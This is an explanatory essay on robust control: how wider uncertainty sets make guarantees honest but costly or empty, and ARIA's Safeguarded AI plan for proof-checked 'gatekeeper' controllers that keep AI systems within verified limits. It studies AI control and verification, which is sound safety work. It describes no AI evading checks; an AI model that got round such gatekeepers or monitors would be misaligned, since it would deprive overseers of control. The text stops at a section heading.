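# Widening uncertainty sets to cover model error: honest guarantees, overcautious controllers and empty bounds

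## Uncertainty sets, guarantees and the cost of widening them

A controller is the part of a machine that measures the machine's condition and chooses its next action, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or the software that keeps a two-wheeled robot upright. Proving in advance that a controller is safe requires a mathematical model of the machine, and no model is exact. Robust control, a branch of engineering, deals with this by proving safety for a whole set of possible models and disturbances. The proof applies to the real machine if the machine lies within that set. A larger set is more likely to include the real machine, but it also adds possibilities that the controller must guard against, most of which will never happen. Past a certain size, no controller can guard against them all.

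Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, give the standard vocabulary. The nominal model is the single best guess, and the model error is the difference between what it predicts and what the real system does. The engineer builds an uncertainty set around the nominal model, containing the models, parameters or disturbances for which the proof must hold. One of their examples is a weight on a spring with imprecisely known friction. The engineer knows only that the damping coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the engineer takes 0.6 as nominal and requires stability for every value in this interval, which is called a parameter bound. Similarly, a disturbance bound caps the size of outside influences such as wind without predicting it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, represent all uncertainty, including wind, motor wear and modelling error, with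 a single disturbance input.

An interval on a named coefficient is a simple case of structured uncertainty, a set that specifies how large the errors are, where they enter the system and how they are linked. The structured singular value measures how much error of this sort a design can tolerate. Doyle and his co-authors mostly prefer cruder sets because the mathematics is easier, but their example of an unknown time delay shows the drawback. A pure delay shifts a signal in time without changing its strength, but the disk-shaped set that covers every possible delay also includes models that amplify or weaken the signal, and the controller has to cope with those too. "The price we pay is conservativeness," they write. Conservativeness, more commonly called conservatism, is performance that a controller gives up to guard against members of the uncertainty set that do not occur.

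A certificate is a proof that the controller meets its safety requirement for every system in the uncertainty set. It applies to the real system only if the set is honest, meaning that it contains that system.

### One number to control

Let x be a single quantity, say the pressure in a boiler, on a scale where the safe range runs from −1 to 1. At each step the controller adds a correction u and the outside world adds a disturbance w, so the next value is

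x' = x + u + w.

Safety requires |x| ≤ 1. The controller knows x when it chooses u, but not w, and it can push by at most 0.5 in either direction. The engineer assumes that |w| ≤ W. Output is worth more when the controller holds x closer to 1.

To reach a set-point r, the controller chooses u = r − x, and the next value of x is r + w. The worst upward push takes x to r + W, so safety requires r + W ≤ 1, and the highest certifiable set-point is 1 − W. Returning to r after a push of size W takes a correction of the same size, which the controller can make as long as W is at most 0.5.

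Above 0.5 every controller fails, however clever. Take W = 0.6 and start at x = 0. If the disturbance pushes upward by 0.6 at every step, a controller pushing back with its full 0.5 still loses 0.1 each time, and x passes the limit on the eleventh step. The certified region, meaning the states from which some controller can stay safe for every member of the uncertainty set, is therefore the whole range from −1 to 1 for any W up to 0.5, and empty beyond it. (Whether feedback can hold an uncertain system inside a region for ever is an old question: Bertsekas studied it in 1972, in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*.)

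Now let the true bound on the disturbance be 0.1, and compare four engineers who assume different things.

| Assumed bound W | Certified set-point | Where x can really go | The certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.05 | false |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | honest, with no margin wasted |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | honest but costly |
| 0.6 | none | – | none exists |

The engineer who assumed 0.05 has the most productive boiler and a mathematically correct proof, but the proof's premise is wrong. If the real pushes are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, x breaks the limit on one step in four. The engineer who assumed 0.3 never sees x above 0.8, and so gives up output to keep a fifth of a unit of unused headroom.

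*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the same two mistakes in robots that learn. Too large a disturbance bound typically leaves a safe set so small that the robot can hardly do its task, while a bound that misses the actual model error "can end all safety guarantees". *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an example of the second, more dangerous mistake in tests of a safeguard for a two-wheeled balancing robot. On the linear model used in the proof, the safeguard stayed safe at all 16 corners of its uncertainty set, though in the hardest case only about 0.007 of the 1.18 newton-metres of torque was left to spare. On a more realistic nonlinear model, it passed a gentle test but ran out of allowable actions in a harsher one outside the certified set, so the certificate was sound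 for the linear model but did not carry over to the nonlinear one.

An engineer has to estimate the true bound of 0.1 from data. The largest push in any finite log is at most the true bound and usually somewhat below it, so using that value as W usually makes the set too small to guarantee safety. Coverage is the probability that a bound estimated from data contains the true error. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) makes coverage an explicit condition by requiring the model error to lie, with a stated probability, inside a set chosen from the available data. Even then, the bound rests on assumptions, such as how smoothly the error varies from one state to the next. Doyle and his colleagues concede that some "leap of faith" always remains, since no finite number of experiments can cover everything a real system might do.

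### Why a wider set cannot improve the guarantee

Let D be an uncertainty set and D⁺ a larger one that contains it.

1. A controller that keeps the system safe from some state for every member of D⁺ also does so for every member of D, so the certified region for D⁺ lies inside the certified region for D.
2. Any controller's worst result over D⁺ is no better than its worst result over D, and by line 1 D⁺ leaves no additional controllers to choose from, so the best guaranteed performance cannot rise.

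*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) states the substance of line 1 as a lemma and omits the proof as straightforward. The second half of the lemma is that a stronger actuator never invalidates a certificate and may make a new one possible. If the boiler's controller could push by 0.7 instead of 0.5, the engineer who assumed W = 0.6 could certify a set-point of 0.4.

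"Shrink" here includes staying the same size. In the boiler, the certified region does not change until W reaches 0.5, while the set-point falls from 1 to 0.5. At W = 0.51, no set-point is left. An engineer who has watched performance decline gradually over several rounds of added caution therefore cannot tell from the numbers that the next round will remove the guarantee altogether.

Other systems have this cliff too. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for the disturbance size beyond which no controller can succeed. For a system whose state carries over unchanged from one step to the next, as x does, this limit equals the strength of the control, 0.5, and does not depend on the width of the safe range. Above this limit, a boiler with ten times the pressure range would fail later, but it would still fail. If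 the state doubled at each step instead, the limit would halve to 0.25. In that system, the certified region also narrows as the disturbance grows, from |x| ≤ 0.5 with no disturbance to |x| ≤ 0.25 at the limit, and is empty beyond it.

MathWorks' guide *Robustness and Worst-Case Analysis* plots a similar curve for a fixed controller as the uncertainty grows. The curve shows the worst-case amplification of a signal, such as a disturbance, so lower is better. The amplification is about 1 with no uncertainty, about 1.2 at the level specified in the model and about 2.5 at twice that level. At 2.3 times the specified level it becomes infinite because the system is unstable. This curve bends upward before it ends, whereas the boiler's set-point falls in a straight line to the edge.

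The proof has two limits. First, it compares guarantees but doesn't establish whether they are true. Moving from W = 0.05 to W = 0.1 lowers the guaranteed set-point, but it is still right because the higher guarantee was false. Second, the proof ranks two sets only when one contains the other, so a set's shape matters as well as its size. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) limits the total effort of a disturbance over time instead of the size of each push, which permits a short, large peak but not an endless run of them. Suppose the boiler's engineer can justify a total of 0.6 for all pushes, where the hopeless assumption allowed 0.6 at every step. Then no sequence of pushes can carry x more than 0.6 above its set-point, and a set-point of 0.4 can be certified.

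### Safety filters

Many controllers run without a certificate, including many produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. An engineer can still use such a controller with a safety filter, which passes through the actions it can certify and replaces the rest. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region, are one way to build such a filter.

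For the boiler, the filter requires x + u to lie within 1 − W of zero, so that no permitted disturbance can take the next value outside the limits. If x is 0.85 and a learned controller proposes u = +0.1, the filter changes u to +0.05 when W = 0.1 and to −0.15 when W = 0.3. When W = 0.6, it changes u to −0.45, which the actuator can deliver, but the next disturbance can raise x to 1. The filter then requires u = −0.6, and the actuator stops at −0.5. A filter that looks only one step ahead can therefore allow an action that leads to a state where no available action meets its requirement. This is why Hsu and colleagues define an ideal filter by the maximal safe set, the set of all states from which safety is possible for all time, and have it intervene only when an action would leave that set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs besides correct optimisation: fresh state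 estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### Conservative or vacuous

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that hard safety constraints can become "overly conservative or even infeasible". These are different conditions, though people often confuse them, perhaps because both come from excessive caution.

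A conservative guarantee still supports a working controller, but with a measurable loss, which is 0.2 of set-point for the engineer who assumed 0.3. A vacuous guarantee is true but useless. For example, the statement that every controller certified against W = 0.6 keeps the boiler safe is true only because no such controller exists.

The model can also make a guarantee vacuous. Hsu and his co-authors mention an "agnostic" model in which the next state equals the disturbance, and the disturbance can be any state. This model fits every recording of every system, so its uncertainty set is always honest, but it excludes nothing. Elsewhere they describe a robot in a static room that avoids all collisions by never moving. In that case a certified action exists, but the robot is useless to the customer. Whether a guarantee is conservative or vacuous therefore depends partly on the task. If the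 boiler has to run at 0.75 to cover its fuel bill, a certificate at 0.7 is worthless to its owner.

Conservatism and empty results also need different remedies. A tighter bound or a more finely structured set will usually recover some of the performance lost to conservatism. According to the 2025 review, however, the loss may instead come from the choice of certificate or from numerical approximation, and then better data about the disturbance will not help much. When a solver finds no certificate, one may still exist. If the formulas of Trodden and colleagues show that none does, the engineer has to justify a smaller disturbance, buy a stronger actuator or relax the requirements.

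### Three meanings of "competitive"

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems that carry a proof of safety relative to a mathematical model of the world. They ask that this model conservatively overapproximate the system's relevant effects where feasible. Dalrymple, the lead author, was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues the same idea. The paper also argues that these systems could be safe while "remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". By the proof above, conservative modelling and competitiveness are in tension, and the degree of tension depends on what the guaranteed system is competing with.

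One option is to compare a controller with the best safe controller that knows the true system. For the boiler, that controller knows that the bound is 0.1, though not what each push will be, and it sits at 0.9. The engineer who assumed 0.1 matches it, and the one who assumed 0.3 falls 22 per cent short. This comparison isolates the effect of conservatism. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use it in the main theorem of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, which proves that a learner behind an ideal filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes a filter built on the largest set in which the real system can stay safe. An over-wide uncertainty set violates that assumption, and the paper cautions that an overly restrictive safe set may hinder performance. Outside simulations and worked examples, nobody knows the true system well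 enough to make this comparison.

Anyone can run an uncertified controller as a baseline, but a fair comparison must count its failures. Suppose one holds the boiler at 0.95 and breaks the limit on a quarter of steps. If each breach is as bad as losing c units of output, its average score is 0.95 − c/4. The certified controller at 0.9 does better once c exceeds 0.2, and the one at 0.7 does better once c exceeds 1. For a breach that sets off an alarm, c might be below 0.2, while for one that bursts the boiler it is far above 1. Ignoring breaches would always favour the uncertified controller. Dalrymple and colleagues' wording comes closest to this comparison but does not settle whether to count the unguaranteed system's failures.

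Another baseline is present practice, which is seldom optimal and has its own safety margins. If the boiler's operators have always kept it at 0.6 because of a past scare, the controller certified at 0.7 increases output and comes with a proof, though it still leaves much of the boiler's capacity unused. If they have held it at 0.85 for years without a breach, the same controller reduces output, and the owner would have to decide whether the proof alone justifies the loss.

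## ARIA's plan to show that guaranteed controllers are worth having

ARIA put £59 million behind the idea that an AI system with a safety proof could also be worth using. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple (2024) objected to how developers test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Testers count a model's unsafe answers to a finite list of questions, and then the public asks it other questions. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition in an infinite family. He proposed to get it from a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another within agreed limits. It works in four steps.

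1. AI models help experts in a field such as electricity supply to write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the grid responds to events and actions, and a safety specification, which sets out the outcomes to avoid. Human teams audit both.
2. Reinforcement learning turns a frontier model into a controller for the task, in a form that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the resulting certificate.
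4. In operation, a backup controller takes over whenever the system cannot verify the main one. The backup performs less well but has a stronger guarantee, over a wider range of situations.

The last step is effectively a safety filter. The third step means that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A specification might cap the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Dalrymple later relaxed the standard of proof in version 1.1 of the thesis, which also admits estimates that are certain to be correct only as computation grows without limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. Some of the programme's guarantees could therefore have been weaker than a certificate in the robust-control sense.

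### Where model error enters

People and AI systems introduce model error when they write the world model of the grid. The checker can confirm every line of a proof about that model, but it cannot detect or remove this error because it does not compare the model with the actual grid.

In their definition of a guaranteed safe system, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model that overapproximates the relevant effects "if feasible", meaning that its uncertainty set includes at least everything the real system can do. ARIA gave its theory teams the same goal. Its page about the funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, describes languages that would "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. But because of the words "if feasible", where nobody can overapproximate the effects, a system can still meet the definition with a model that omits things the real system can do.

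The same authors rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3 human experts have fully audited a set of causal models, and at level 4 someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. For a physical controller, that is close to the "agnostic" model of Hsu and his co-authors, which excludes nothing, so level 5 is unlikely to yield a working controller.

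Dalrymple's thesis calls for a modelling language that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, as in a forecast that gives tomorrow's demand a 90 per cent chance of staying below some level, while Knightian uncertainty is only a range of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian, since it may not be possible to build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable. The world model would list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to check the specification against each of them. The resulting guarantee is honest if the set is broad enough, but that breadth reduces the controller's performance.

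They also give a simple rule for including model error in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A controller that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A home battery controller that acts every 15 minutes takes 35,040 steps a year. Its guarantee for the year is 96.6 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 3 per cent, too low to be useful, if ε is one in ten thousand. An engineer would have to justify an ε of one in a million from data, which is hard for a system that includes the weather and several thousand householders.

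The thesis also proposes monitoring the system while it runs, as a further defence. Software compares incoming measurements with the assumptions in the proof and raises an alarm when they disagree. This can reveal that an uncertainty set no longer covers the real system's behaviour, but the alarm may come too late if the system can go wrong quickly.

### The dispute over physical world models

Some critics doubt that anyone can build such models for much of the physical world. Formal verification deduces guarantees from a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like such rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to get models and data about initial conditions accurate enough for strong guarantees. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds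 said that the models some proposals need would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He added that building verified tools in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physics is complete for everyday purposes, because the Standard Model and general relativity cover everything short of extremes such as black holes and the early universe. He added that each engineering discipline has its own formal models and design rules, grounded in experiment. More practically, he argued that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify arbitrary existing ones.

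One commenter thought the step from fundamental physics to engineering was much less secure than this. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often fit them to measurements instead of deriving them. A person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under high pressure. The commenter wrote that in most situations "we vastly overengineer systems" to dampen effects that nobody can model well.

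That remark is meant as an objection to proofs, but it also describes how conservatism works in practice. Engineers who lack a good model of an effect can still bound it and allow for it with extra material or unused capacity. They need a defensible limit on the effect, which they have for friction in a bearing but mostly lack for how a new molecule acts in the human body. On this reading, the critics are right about biology, and the open question for machinery is how much margin a defensible bound would require.

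Another commenter argued that better physics would not be enough to prove that a program's harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. That proof would need a model of every system the program might reach, which makes it far harder than the feasible task of proving that the program never runs two motors against each other. When a reader pressed Omohundro on how far his claims went, he said his aim was narrower. He wanted infrastructure, such as hardware and cryptography, that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break.

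Dalrymple and colleagues had answered the general objection before Dickson wrote. They point out that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. This keeps the guarantee accurate, but the battery example shows that it may then guarantee very little. They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference is weak, because a planner needs only one route to succeed and can correct its course along the way, whereas a proof has to cover everything that might happen. Finally, they argue that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make the necessary uncertainty set smaller.

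### Choosing domains with small model error

The call for applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), came out on 7 August 2024, about two weeks before Dickson's article. It covered Technical Area 3 of the programme and was meant to counter the view that a safety guarantee adds no economic value to what mainstream AI already offers. ARIA wanted tools or autonomous controllers that would improve both performance and robustness over existing operations. Its stretch goal was for an operator to be using one by 2028 in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams and planned a second phase with a little over £8 million for two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product.

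Two of ARIA's seven criteria for a suitable domain concern model error. The domain had to be "known in principle", which ruled out problems where scientists disagree about how the system works or cannot measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should instead be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". The domain also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning that small errors in the starting conditions do not make the forecast useless. These criteria select domains where an honest uncertainty set can be fairly small. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but a success there would be weak evidence about domains that fail the criteria. ARIA did not apply the criteria strictly, since its list of examples includes weather prediction, the textbook case of sensitivity to starting conditions.

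Another criterion required an existing predictor or controller, so that teams could measure any improvement. ARIA also wanted domains where AI is not yet used because it is too unreliable. The existing controller in such a domain is unlikely to be an uncertified AI, so the natural comparison is with present practice. A guaranteed controller that beat present practice would be worth having. But the comparison would not measure how much performance the guarantee sacrificed, because an uncertified controller might have done better still.

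In his thesis, Dalrymple assigned that harder comparison to Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part of the programme. A learned controller with verified safety bounds was to perform better and be more resilient than "non-certified baselines" in simulation. He also set a much lower threshold, arguing that rival AI developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems if the work took less than 15 years and these systems delivered more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. He thought the prevailing estimate was 3 per cent and hoped that a successful programme would raise it to 6. A guaranteed controller could therefore serve his strategic purpose while performing far worse than an uncertified one, though that would give an individual customer no reason to choose it.

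### SAGEflex

Electricity networks suit the criteria well because the physics of power flow is settled and much of the difficulty comes from the number of devices. Nine teams received first-phase funding, according to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One team, led by Thomas Morstyn, worked on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. The university's project page, *SAGEflex*, lists the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026.

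Small changes in when these devices draw power could together match the output of several large power plants, but a central controller could not direct millions of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device learns its own policy for making decisions. The Oxford team believed that grid operators had not adopted this approach because it lacked safety guarantees. The team planned to build a series of increasingly large test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions, and then to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper.

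The team's laboratory page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two key outputs but no separate collection of test problems. One output concerns data centres that adjust their power use to steady the grid's frequency. The other is a training method for home devices. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) tests this method on three simulated networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 devices. That range of sizes resembles a small version of the planned series of test problems.

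The largest electricity network has 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps, 333 small generators and no vehicles. Each device has its own small neural network, which takes eight local quantities as input, including the time, the electricity price and the local voltage, and never communicates with the others. During training, a simulator solves the power-flow equations for each quarter-hour of a day and calculates how changing each home's power would affect any breach of the voltage limits. The method uses these calculations to adjust the policies, and updates the penalty on breaches between rounds. Training takes 15 minutes on one workstation. Over 31 test days the policies cost about 12 per cent less than a naive rule that leaves batteries idle and runs generators at full power.

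To see the effect of the voltage signal, Zhou and colleagues also trained the devices without it. The voltage limits are 95 and 105 per cent of nominal. On one test day, the devices trained on prices alone pushed the voltage up to 108.6 per cent, at a total cost of $4,452. With the voltage signal, the peak fell to just under 106 per cent and the cost rose about 6 per cent, to $4,724.

That 6 per cent is the cost of a smaller breach rather than of a guarantee, because the voltage still went above the limit. A penalty discourages breaches across the training days but doesn't rule them out on any particular day. These policies could not be certified to keep voltages within the limits, since any uncertainty set that includes the day of the breach contains a counterexample. Removing the last breach, and then proving that none can occur, might add a good deal to the cost or hardly anything.

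The experiment also barely tests model error. Weather, demand and prices in the test month were new to the policies, but the same network model produced both the training and the test results. Real network models go out of date as people install solar panels, so ARIA's call listed keeping them current as one of its example problems. Grid operators already pay for protection against forecast error when they schedule power plants, and a certified version of SAGEflex would also have had to cover errors in the network model.

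*GradMAP* does not compare a certified controller with an uncertified one. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with four other ways of training neural networks and with the naive rule, and none of these controllers is certified.

ARIA did not expect first-phase teams to have such a figure yet. It had asked them for test problems, data, evaluation methods and a credible route to deployment. The work it highlights from SAILS, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains, is of this kind and includes more than 80 interviews with people in the industry, a library of mathematical models and a shortlist of promising applications. Another Oxford team set out to analyse automated business processes with probabilistic models and PRISM, an established verification tool.

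### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA later cancelled both parts of the programme in which the comparisons were due. Technical Area 2 ended first, late in 2025, before ARIA had chosen anyone to receive its £18 million award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Many of the abilities the award would have paid for now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he had thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

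The agency then dropped the second phase of physical applications but let the existing pilot projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA explains on its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA concluded from the pace of frontier AI that this assumption was false, and it saw a more urgent need for guaranteed tools in cybersecurity.

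Dalrymple became a technical adviser to the programme and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She also wrote that ARIA had already decided to move the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and she named cybersecurity as the first area of application.

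None of these reasons concerns conservatism. ARIA did not report that guaranteed controllers performed badly, and it stopped before the phase in which teams would have built them for physical systems. The change also does not settle the dispute with Dickson in his favour. Ammann still includes physical control in the programme's scope and gives grid balancing as one example, although the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

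The new focus moves the work to a field where model error is a smaller problem. ARIA noted in 2024 that the world model for software is implicit in the logic of the specification, and it left verified software out of that year's call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. Software proofs still depend on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. In its current call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs with clearly stated threat models and assumptions, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. An attack outside the threat model would correspond to a disturbance outside the uncertainty set.

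## The Caltech flexible structure: controllers built for different levels of assumed error

More than thirty years before ARIA's programme began, engineers were measuring on real hardware how much performance is lost by allowing for model error. Robust control was developed in response to a weakness in an earlier method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which computes the best controller for a linear model subject to random disturbances. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that such a controller is not guaranteed to tolerate any model error. Its full abstract is "There are none." In Doyle's example, an arbitrarily small change in the system's response makes the optimal controller unstable. *Robust Control of Flexible Structures* (Balas, 1990) cites laboratory work in which LQG controllers for a flexible structure did well only when engineers knew its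 parameters accurately, and became unstable when those parameters changed by 25 per cent.

### Describing an error by frequency

If an engineer shakes a linear system at a steady frequency, it vibrates at the same frequency, but with a different strength and a shift in time. In the model, a complex number P represents both changes at each frequency. Additive uncertainty adds an error of limited size, so the true response is P + Wδ, where W is the largest error the engineer allows for at that frequency and δ is any complex number of size at most 1. Multiplicative uncertainty makes the error a fraction of the response, P(1 + Wδ), so a W of 0.1 means an error of up to 10 per cent. The additive form suits behaviour that the model leaves out, such as fast vibrations, while the multiplicative form suits a motor or sensor whose strength the engineer knows to within a few per cent.

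One of Balas's examples has a nominal response of 2 to slow oscillations and an additive error of 0.2 at every frequency, which is a 10 per cent error for slow oscillations. The nominal response weakens as the frequency increases, reaching 0.2 at about 32 cycles per second. From there on, the error can be as large as the response, so even the direction in which the system will move when pushed is uncertain. A robust controller has to act very weakly at these frequencies.

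The small-gain condition turns this into a test. A signal that passes through the error travels round the rest of the loop and comes back to the error. If it returns weaker than it left, at every frequency, it dies away and the system is stable. With an additive error of size W and a controller K, the condition is

|W · K/(1 − PK)| < 1 at every frequency.

The rest of the loop may amplify a signal by any factor below 5 when W is 0.2, but only by factors below 2.5 when W is 0.4. A wider uncertainty set therefore requires a weaker controller. For a single error when only its size is known, the test is no stricter than necessary, because for any loop that fails, some permitted error would destabilise it.

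### Why structure changes the answer

Models of most machines have errors in several places, and the small-gain condition can then be far too strict. Suppose two components are uncertain, and a matrix M describes how the rest of the loop carries signals from the two errors back to them at one frequency. If the rows of M are (0, 5) and (0.05, 0), the loop amplifies signals fivefold in one direction and shrinks them to a twentieth in the other.

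If each error affects only its own component, a signal has to pass through both errors to return to its starting point. Each trip around this loop multiplies the signal by 5 × 0.05 × δ₁δ₂, or 0.25 δ₁δ₂. The signal can sustain itself only if δ₁δ₂ equals 4, which requires at least one error of size 2 or more, so the system is safe against any pair of errors smaller than 2.

The plain norm of M, the most it can amplify any signal, is 5. A small-gain test based on that norm allows errors only up to 0.2, a tenth as large, because it also covers errors that leak from one component into the other. A leak of 0.2 combined with the fivefold path does create a self-sustaining loop. But if the two components sit in separate boxes with no connection between them, no such leak exists, and an engineer who uses the plain norm weakens the controller unnecessarily.

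The structured singular value, written μ, removes this waste. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and makes the loop unstable, or zero if no such error exists:

μ(M) = 1 / min{ size of Δ : Δ has the permitted structure and det(I + MΔ) = 0 }.

In the example μ is 0.5. If the real errors are at most 1, the μ test passes with a factor of two to spare, while the norm test fails by a factor of five for the same controller and machine. The unstructured set is wider, and here its guarantee is ten times worse. Designers of barrier-function filters can get a similar improvement by linking related errors, and grid planners can get one by setting a budget for the total of many forecast errors.

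Computing μ directly is hard, but changing units gives a good estimate. If the engineer measures one of the two signals in units ten times larger, the 5 and the 0.05 in the matrix both become 0.5. The errors do not change, because each compares a component's signal with itself. The plain norm of the rescaled matrix is 0.5, which equals μ. In general, the smallest norm that any such rescaling D can produce is an upper bound on μ. Balas reports that this bound is exact for up to three unstructured blocks of error, and that in the worst larger case anyone had found, a lower bound on μ was about 85 per cent of the upper bound.

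### D-K iteration

To design a controller rather than analyse a given one, Balas used D-K iteration, which alternates between the scaling D and the controller K.

1. The engineer draws the nominal model, the errors and the controller as one loop, scaled so that the design meets its requirements when μ is at most 1. The performance requirement enters as one more error, a fictitious one that feeds the remaining vibration back in as a disturbance. If the loop stays stable even with this addition, the vibration stays within its limit for every real error in the set.
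2. Leaving D at 1, the engineer computes the controller that makes the plain norm of the loop as small as possible. This is a standard problem with reliable methods of solution.
3. Holding that controller fixed, the engineer finds the best scaling D at each frequency and so obtains the upper bound on μ. If the bound is at most 1 everywhere, the design is finished.
4. If not, the engineer fits a simple function of frequency to the scalings, builds it into the loop and computes a new controller for the rescaled problem.
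5. The engineer repeats steps 3 and 4 until the bound reaches 1 or stops falling.

Each half of D-K iteration finds the best answer to its own problem, but the two together may settle on a controller that is not the best overall. A weak guarantee can therefore result from the search, and the engineer can check for this only by starting again from a different scaling. Any controller that passes the test in step 3 still has a valid certificate.

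### A structure made to be hard to control

In *Robustness and Performance Trade-offs in Control Design for Flexible Structures*, Balas and Doyle (1994) used this procedure on a small tower hung from a ceiling at Caltech. The tower imitated the large, light orbiting structures from which space agencies wanted to point instruments accurately. Engineers cannot test such structures properly under gravity. The tower was 1.65 metres tall and had two storeys, with three thin aluminium columns joining triangular platforms. Three actuators that worked like loudspeaker coils pushed along the diagonals of the first storey. Three accelerometers measured the motion of the second platform, and a pulsed jet of air shook it.

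The tower had six vibration modes, or natural patterns of swaying and twisting, with frequencies between 1.17 and 4.43 cycles per second. Two of them were 0.02 cycles per second apart. The six damping ratios were between 0.9 and 1.8 per cent, so the most lightly damped mode lost only about 6 per cent of its swing in each cycle.

A simpler controller needs hardly any model. If an actuator and a sensor are at the same point, the actuator can oppose whatever velocity the sensor measures, and in principle this always adds damping. Balas designed the tower so that this would not help much. Even if the actuators held the first storey still, the second would go on swaying. The controller needed a model because it had to act on one storey to damp the other's motion.

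A computer model based on the tower's design was not accurate enough. The conference version of the work, *Robustness and Performance Tradeoffs in Control Design for Flexible Structures* (Balas and Doyle, 1990), lists predicted frequencies 11 to 24 per cent below the measured ones. Balas and Doyle attributed the errors to taut sensor cables that stiffened the columns, the neglected effect of gravity, and friction in the actuators. They then fitted a six-mode model to measurements of the tower and used it as the nominal model.

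They scored each controller by dividing the highest vibration peak with control by the highest peak without it. A score of 1 means no improvement, and 0.1 means the controller removed nine-tenths of the peak. They also had a predicted score for each design, the best they could guarantee for the worst disturbance and the worst system in the uncertainty set.

### Treating model error as noise

Balas and Doyle designed the first six controllers without allowing for any model uncertainty. They assumed only sensor noise, and more of it with each design. In simulations on the nominal model, all six were stable and achieved their predicted scores, which ranged from 0.067 to 0.472. On the real tower, the first five were unstable. The sixth was stable but scored 0.87, so it removed only 13 per cent of the peak.

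All five failures occurred because the controllers reacted strongly enough at high frequencies to excite the columns' bending at around 40 cycles per second, a motion the six-mode model left out. Treating such an error as noise misses the risk of instability, because changing a stable system can make it unstable but adding noise to it never does. Assuming a lot of noise eventually produced a stable controller, but only by making it react less at low frequencies as well, where the model was good.

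For the next designs, Balas and Doyle included an additive uncertainty that was small between 1 and 5 cycles per second and large at high frequencies, where the model left out so much. That change alone lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.087. This tenfold improvement, the largest effect in the experiment, came from specifying the frequencies at which the model was poor. The factor of ten overstates what a competent designer would gain, because few engineers would have stopped at the noise-only designs, which Balas and Doyle call an extreme example.

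### From 0 to 25 per cent

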